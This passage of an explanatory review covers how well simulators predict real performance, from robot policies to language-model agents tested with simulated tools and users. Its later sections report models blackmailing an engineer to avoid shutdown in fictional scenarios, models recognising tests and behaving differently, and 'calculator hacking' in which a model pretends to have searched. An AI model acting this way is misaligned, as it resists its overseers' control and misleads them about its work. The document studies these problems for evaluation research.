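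The Pearson correlation, averaged over the kinds of change, was 0.79 for a simulator called REALM, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. SIMPLER's correlation had been 0.92 in its developers' own tests. The two SIMPLER figures are not directly comparable, because the new study used different policies and tasks and could not include SIMPLER in the tests with unfamiliar objects. But Jain and colleagues note that SIMPLER agrees poorly with reality for recent policies. Its photographic backgrounds only work with a fixed camera, while most of the newer policies also use a camera on the robot's moving wrist.

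Averages can also hide large differences between test conditions. VLA-Arena's simulated scores ranked the five policies in the same order as their real-world scores when the instructions changed, but the rank correlation was zero when the scene's appearance changed.

REALM also came closest to matching the real robot on which changes hurt the policies most. In both, unfamiliar objects hurt performance the most and changes in appearance the least. The study therefore recommends making simulated difficulties as severe as real ones. This is sensible advice, but the evidence linking realistic difficulty to correct ranking comes from only three simulators.

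Users can also improve agreement by giving each policy a little extra training in the simulator before testing it there. In REALM, this raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88 and lowered MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' sensitivity to the different changes matched reality less well than with no extra training, perhaps because the policies had memorised the simulated tasks and relied less on the instructions.

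Jain and colleagues found much the same in PolaRiS. Without extra training, the correlation between simulated and real scores was too low to rank policies accurately, so they briefly trained every policy on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in scenes not used in the test. Training for too long lowered the correlation again.

The extra training mainly gets the policies used to simulated images. When Jain and colleagues gave one policy real images and simulated physics, its performance did not drop, but with simulated images and real physics it dropped by about 25%. The drawback of this training is that the simulator then tests a slightly altered copy of the policy, and a policy that adapts unusually well to simulated images may get an unfair advantage.

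### Correct rankings with wrong success rates

*GSWorld* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested two policies trained only on real data, on four tasks with a real arm and its simulated copy. $\pi_0$ averaged 55% in reality and 43.5% in simulation, while ACT averaged 50% and about 41%. The simulator ranked the two policies correctly but underestimated both scores by roughly 10 percentage points.

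Li and colleagues mainly want simulation to rank policies correctly, rather than to match their real scores, because a developer who is improving a policy mostly needs to know whether the new version is better than the old one. But the decision whether to use a robot at all can depend on the score itself. If a customer required a 50% success rate, the simulated score would wrongly rule out $\pi_0$.

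Adding a fixed correction to the simulated scores would help only a little. In simulation, $\pi_0$ scored 52% at placing a bottle on a box and 40% at pouring sauce, but in reality it scored 60% at both. Adding 8 points would correct the first score but leave the second 12 points too low. With ten real attempts per task, some of that difference could be chance.

### Policies trained in the simulator that tests them

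Most of the policies in the robot-arm studies learned mainly from real data, so they had little or no opportunity to learn a simulator's flaws. Kadian and colleagues' nine policies trained in the Habitat simulator, where they could learn its flaws, and the initial correlation between their success in simulation and in reality was only 0.18. Good agreement between simulated and real scores for policies trained on real data is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can predict the real scores of policies trained inside it.

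Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds on the same four tasks. They trained policies in GSWorld over five rounds. In each round after the first, they let the current policy fail in simulation, reset the scene to a moment when the task could still be completed, and generated demonstrations of how to finish it. This method, called DAgger, trains a policy to recover from its own mistakes.

| Policy | Simulation | Reality | Simulation minus reality |
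|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, real training data | 40.5% | 50% | −9.5 |
| $\pi_0$, real training data | 43.5% | 55% | −11.5 |
| Trained in GSWorld, round 1 | 35% | 30% | +5 |
| Round 2 | 46% | 38.75% | +7.25 |
| Round 3 | 54.5% | 47.5% | +7 |
| Round 4 | 65% | 56.25% | +8.75 |
| Round 5 | 75% | 63.75% | +11.25 |

Each group of policies did better in the environment it had trained in, whether that was the real world or the GSWorld simulator. As a result, the round 2 policy ranked above $\pi_0$ in simulation, although its success rate on the real robot was about 16 points lower.

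For the five policies trained in GSWorld, the correlation between simulated and real average scores is 0.999. Adding the two policies with real training data lowers it to 0.77. GSWorld is therefore good for comparing successive versions of a policy trained inside it, but poor for choosing between simulated and real training data. Each real average comes from only 40 attempts and has a standard error of about 8 points, so the exact figures are uncertain. The change of sign between the two groups is harder to attribute to chance.

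### Repeated selection on one simulator

Developers who keep choosing the policies with the best simulated scores can make those scores less informative, even if the simulator itself doesn't change. Suppose the real success rates of a varied set of policies have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation is then

$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.20^2+0.05^2}} \approx 0.97.$$

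Once the weak policies are removed, the standard deviation of real success among the rest may be only 0.03. With the same simulator errors, the correlation between simulated and real scores then falls to about 0.51. Selection also favours policies whose simulated scores happen to be too high, as in the earlier walking-gait example.

A simulated benchmark also predicts real performance poorly when most policies score near its maximum. Jain and colleagues trained their policies further on the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of this kind, and then tested them on it. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. A difference of a point or two on such a benchmark is very weak evidence of which policy is better in reality.

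Direct evidence that repeated selection weakens a correlation is limited. The closest comes from the GSWorld rounds, each of which targeted failures in the simulator. Over five rounds, the simulated average rose by 40 points and the real one by about 34, so the gap grew from 5 to 11 points. When Jiang and colleagues also trained policies on growing sets of ordinary demonstrations, the gap was 5 points at both the start and the end. This difference is what one would expect if targeted training gradually fits a policy to the simulator. But the extra 6 points are less than the standard error of a single real average, and the simulated scores ranked the rounds correctly throughout. Five rounds of training also involve far less selection than years of competition among many teams on the same benchmark.

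A team can check for this by occasionally running new policies on the real robot, including a few that it rejected because of their simulation scores. If it tests only the policies that scored best in simulation, it cannot find out whether it has been discarding better ones.

### How many policies and trials are enough

A correlation based on a few policies is very uncertain, however many attempts each policy makes. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the following ranges:

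| Number of policies | Observed Pearson correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 9 (Habitat, original settings) | 0.18 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| 9 (Habitat, new settings) | 0.84 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| 8 (RoboWorld) | 0.989 | 0.94 to 1.00 |

The two Habitat intervals overlap, but both come from the same policies, so the overlap alone does not mean that the improvement was due to chance. RoboWorld's interval is narrow because its correlation is so high. The formula also assumes that the policies are a random sample of those the simulator will be used to evaluate. Several versions of one company's model are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

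Real scores are also noisy when they come from few attempts. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points after 20 attempts. The comparison of REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER tested each policy five times on each real task under each kind of change, or about 45 times per kind of change. The standard error is then up to 7.5 points, several times the MMRV values of 0.030 and 0.015 before and after extra training. Noise in the real scores usually lowers a correlation, so a simulator may predict real scores somewhat better than a small study suggests.

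A team would need nearly 400 real attempts with each policy to reliably tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one. A paired study with a few dozen attempts per policy can show that a simulator separates good policies from bad ones, but not that it correctly ranks policies with similar success rates.

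## Language-model agents trained and tested in synthetic environments

Developers of language-model agents could check their simulators against real customers and live software, as roboticists check theirs against real robots. They seldom did so before 2026, although many already used artificial environments for both training and testing.

### The parts of a synthetic environment

An agent reads a request, calls a tool such as a flight search, reads the result, and then calls another tool or replies to the user. A synthetic environment can replace everything in this loop except the model.

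| Part | What it stands for | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented task | A request that someone would really make | It is tidier than real requests, or its conditions are odd |
| Simulated tools | Live software, such as a shop's order system | They return made-up or contradictory results, or never fail |
| Simulated user | The person who made the request | It is more patient and better informed than real people |
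| Automatic grader | A judgement of whether the agent did the job | It rejects good results or accepts bad ones |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an agent that builds synthetic environments automatically. For a type of task, such as trip planning, the agent collects data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes tools to query it. It then creates a task, a program that solves it using only those tools, and a program that checks the answer, and makes the task harder step by step. One resulting task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and there are further conditions on ratings and ticket prices. In a city with 20 hotels, 20 attractions and 30 restaurants, there would be 348,000 ways to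 fill one day, but checking a plan takes only a few lookups.

If the solution fails the check, the agent may change either one until they agree, but both can still be wrong. If the agent misread the 350 yuan as a limit for each restaurant, both could contain that mistake, and training would reward the wrong answer. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but not tasks where the solution and the check share a mistake.

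Tools are also hard to imitate. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) explains that real services are the most faithful option, but those that are easy to access often only let an agent read data, while more complex ones need accounts, setup and a stable connection. Some developers have a second language model generate each tool's replies. This is cheap, but the model may invent facts or lose track of earlier actions, for instance by confirming a cancellation and later listing the same order as active. Simulated tools written in ordinary code track earlier actions reliably but usually take a lot of manual work to write.

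The 20 environments in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) are programs that compute each reply from their current state. A purchase can therefore fail because the account is empty or a coupon has expired, which a stored list of replies would not reflect. Each attempt starts from the same state.

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench has all four parts. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, and the agent must look up and change records while following company policy. The grader passes the agent only if the final database exactly matches the expected one and the agent's replies contain the required information. An agent therefore fails if it solves the customer's problem in an acceptable but unexpected way.

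### Training on invented tasks can transfer

To test whether training on its synthetic agent tasks helps in other environments, DeepSeek-AI took a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and trained it only on those tasks. It then tested the model on τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench), MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, whose environments and tools had not appeared in training, and reports substantial improvements on all three. An earlier model, which had reinforcement learning only in search and coding environments, showed no such improvement. That model was trained separately, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the synthetic tasks.

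These benchmarks differ in how much they simulate. τ²-bench simulates both the user and the company's systems. MCP-Universe uses real servers for navigation, financial data, web browsing and search, and MCP-Mark includes work on GitHub and in a web browser. The experiment is therefore evidence that training transfers from synthetic tools to real ones, but not that it transfers from simulated users to real people.

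The finished DeepSeek-V3.2 matched GPT-5 on τ²-bench (80.3% to 80.2%), with DeepSeek's own model playing the user. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on MCP-Universe (45.9% to 47.9%) and much lower on MCP-Mark (38.0% to 50.9%). This would be expected if the simulated τ²-bench overstated the model's ability, but DeepSeek-AI instead points to the model's tendency to recheck its work until it exceeded its context limit, especially on MCP-Mark. These scores are also weak evidence about the synthetic tasks, which made up only about 5% of the model's 85,000 agent training tasks.

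*QUEST* (2026) extends the approach to longer assignments, using fully synthetic tasks to train research agents that search for facts and write reports with citations. The largest agent performed best overall among recent open-weight agents across eight benchmarks, and it approached or surpassed some closed models. This result shows that synthetic tasks can be enough to produce a strong agent, but it doesn't show how much each training stage contributed, because the training combined several.

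Tests on real services often leave out the services that are hardest to set up. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes agents trained on 3,315 tasks in 526 synthetic environments and tested on MCP-Universe without the tasks that require logging in to GitHub or Notion. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports results on 291 of the 500 tasks in another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, because network restrictions ruled out Slack, Google Workspace and four other servers. These omissions matter because an agent with access to someone's messages and documents can do more harm than one that looks up a route.

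Other studies simulate the user in both training and testing. *AutoForge* (2025) used GPT-4.1 as the user while training on 1,078 tasks in 10 environments, then tested on τ-bench and similar benchmarks. An agent could improve on such a test partly by learning how language models behave when they play customers.

None of these results is strictly zero-shot transfer, because the models had already learned from an enormous amount of real text and DeepSeek's environments contain real data from the internet.

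### Simulated customers are easier to serve

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people and kept the agent (GPT-5.2) and the grader the same. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones, a sim-to-real gap of 14 percentage points. The simulated customers were more polite and forthcoming. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. A simulated customer might give a name, email address and order number in its first message,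 whereas a person might give only a first name and ask for help with a return, leaving the agent to find out the rest.

A simulated customer can be harder to serve without being more realistic. Agents had lower success rates with four models built to imitate users or human conversation than with people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role-playing instructions. Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like the study's participants made some of its habits more human, but its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

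The study also shows that τ-bench's grader poorly reflects customers' opinions. People considered 67% of the conversations that the grader passed to be successful, and 71% of those that it failed, so the two judgements were almost unrelated. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since a customer may be happy to get a refund that company policy forbids. Later audits also found errors in this version of the benchmark. Still, a developer who trained an agent on this grader's rewards could not assume that customers would like the result.

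Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running an older agent, GPT-4o, five times on each task with a simulated user. By design, its success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With participants from the United States, the average was 45.2%.

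This difference of 5 points is what remains after larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never completed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on those it had completed in 60% of simulated attempts. Part of the first error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so it might have completed some of the "0%" tasks if given more simulated attempts. This explains the drop at the 60% level less well, although each level contains only three tasks.

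The errors also differed between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Compared level by level, the simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

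### Checking the simulated user

Researchers have proposed several ways to score how good a simulated user is. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested these methods by introducing ten faults into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal, making the user stop early, or telling it to favour one agent. A method counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its scores reliably dropped.

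Three existing methods detected five or six of the ten faults. None of them detected favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. The methods' combined scores were even higher for simulated users that had been told to accept broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten faults, but they designed it in response to what the older methods had missed, so a fairer test would use new faults.

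They also compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, games and other projects. The simulated user that best reproduced a reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the original people, so developers need to check whichever property they rely on.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

Developers can also use synthetic cases to train a model to behave well, which makes the choice of cases even more important. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of correcting this. Their main test measures how often a model takes the harmful option in three kinds of scenario: blackmail,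 sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar generated scenarios in which the model refuses the harmful option reduced the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

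The training almost eliminated misbehaviour by that score, but did not reduce it in a separate set of automated audits covering a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider such training risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on these scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

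A very different dataset worked better. In its examples, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model, which has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own, gives a careful answer based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Training on this data lowered the rate of harmful behaviour on the original test as much as the best set of scenarios similar to the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did best in the separate audits. The quality of the answers was essential, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the principles.

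The researchers also added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the training conversations. The model then improved faster on the harmful-behaviour test, even though the users' requests were unchanged and the tools were of no use for them. This resembles domain randomisation.

The separate audits are also artificial, so the study shows transfer between synthetic tests, not from tests to real use. But it shows that a low rate of misbehaviour on one test can mean very different things, depending on what the model trained on.

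### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A language model's behaviour can depend on anything in its input, including signs that a situation is artificial. If those signs change how it behaves, its test results may not describe its behaviour in real use. It might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it treats the situation as having no real consequences. A spike sorter can also fail to generalise, but it processes a benchmark recording in the same way as any other recording.

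In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall, and the highest score on transcripts of agents using tools was 0.95.

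*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, using the questions that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models tested from three companies, Claude Opus 4.6 (0.89), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.87) and GPT-5.4 (0.83), each scored higher than the same company's earlier models. All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

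The scores also depend on which models the real conversations come from. Every model tested rated real conversations with Claude models as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models. A different mix can change the scores enough to reorder the ranking, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. One way to check is to read the model's written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. This is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

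There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed too. OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work in which training against covert misbehaviour made it rarer but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from models recognising tests more often.

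### Forecasts checked against real use

Building a test from real conversations can make it more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, so the test combines real and artificial material, as a hybrid recording does. An automatic grader then checks the reply for misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations, so the researchers can compare their forecast with what happened.

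The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of the same 13 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

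The correlation makes the method look more accurate than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. The same problem arose with robot policies of very different ability. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tested the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The new method was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall. Where rates had changed by at least half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, it was more accurate than the simple assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

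The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The largest errors arose mainly because the test system did not work exactly like the real one. Differences between old and new conversations mattered less. Williams and colleagues estimate that with an exact copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

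They also checked whether GPT-5.2 could tell these simulated conversations from real ones.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% |

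The conventional tests were almost perfectly recognisable, while the simulated conversations looked like real ones. GPT-5.2's results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97, well above any score in *EvalDetectBench*. This is probably because the material was easier to sort, since the model often relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The two measures also differed sharply on SWE-Bench, where the model always identified the transcripts as tests when asked but never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning while doing the tasks.

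Agent sessions are harder to simulate than chats because they can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. The researchers used another model to simulate the tools' replies in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A classifier was given a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to identify the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the simulating model had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only versions of online services.

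Outside researchers do not have access to OpenAI's conversations, but they could use public data for a rough independent check of a company's claims. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Where artificial tests remain necessary

A test based on ordinary use will usually miss rare events. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one. A million conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about three in a million, which could mean hundreds of failures for a product with hundreds of millions of conversations. A synthetic test can present a dangerous situation as often as the developer likes, but it cannot show how often that situation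 will arise in ordinary use.

Old conversations also cannot show how people will use an ability that earlier models lacked. Some tests are too dangerous to run on real systems because an unreleased model might leak private data or delete files.

Synthetic environments also make comparisons fairer. Every agent can start from the same database, and if one fails, the developer can restore the database, change one thing and run the task again. Because the developer knows the right answer, a program can score thousands of attempts without human judges. With human customers, no two conversations are the same, and comparing several agents can require hundreds of participants.

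Despite these advantages, a synthetic score can misrepresent real performance, because a simulated customer can be too helpful, a grader can reward the wrong result, and a model can detect that it is being tested. Repeating such a test thousands of times makes the score more precise but does not remove these errors. Using several simulated users might not help either, since most of the general-purpose models in the study with 451 people erred in the same direction.

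Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with real users, covering every domain and including both easy and hard cases. Developers should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. For safety tests, *The Evaluation Differential* proposes limiting the claims developers make when a model behaves differently in testing and in real use.
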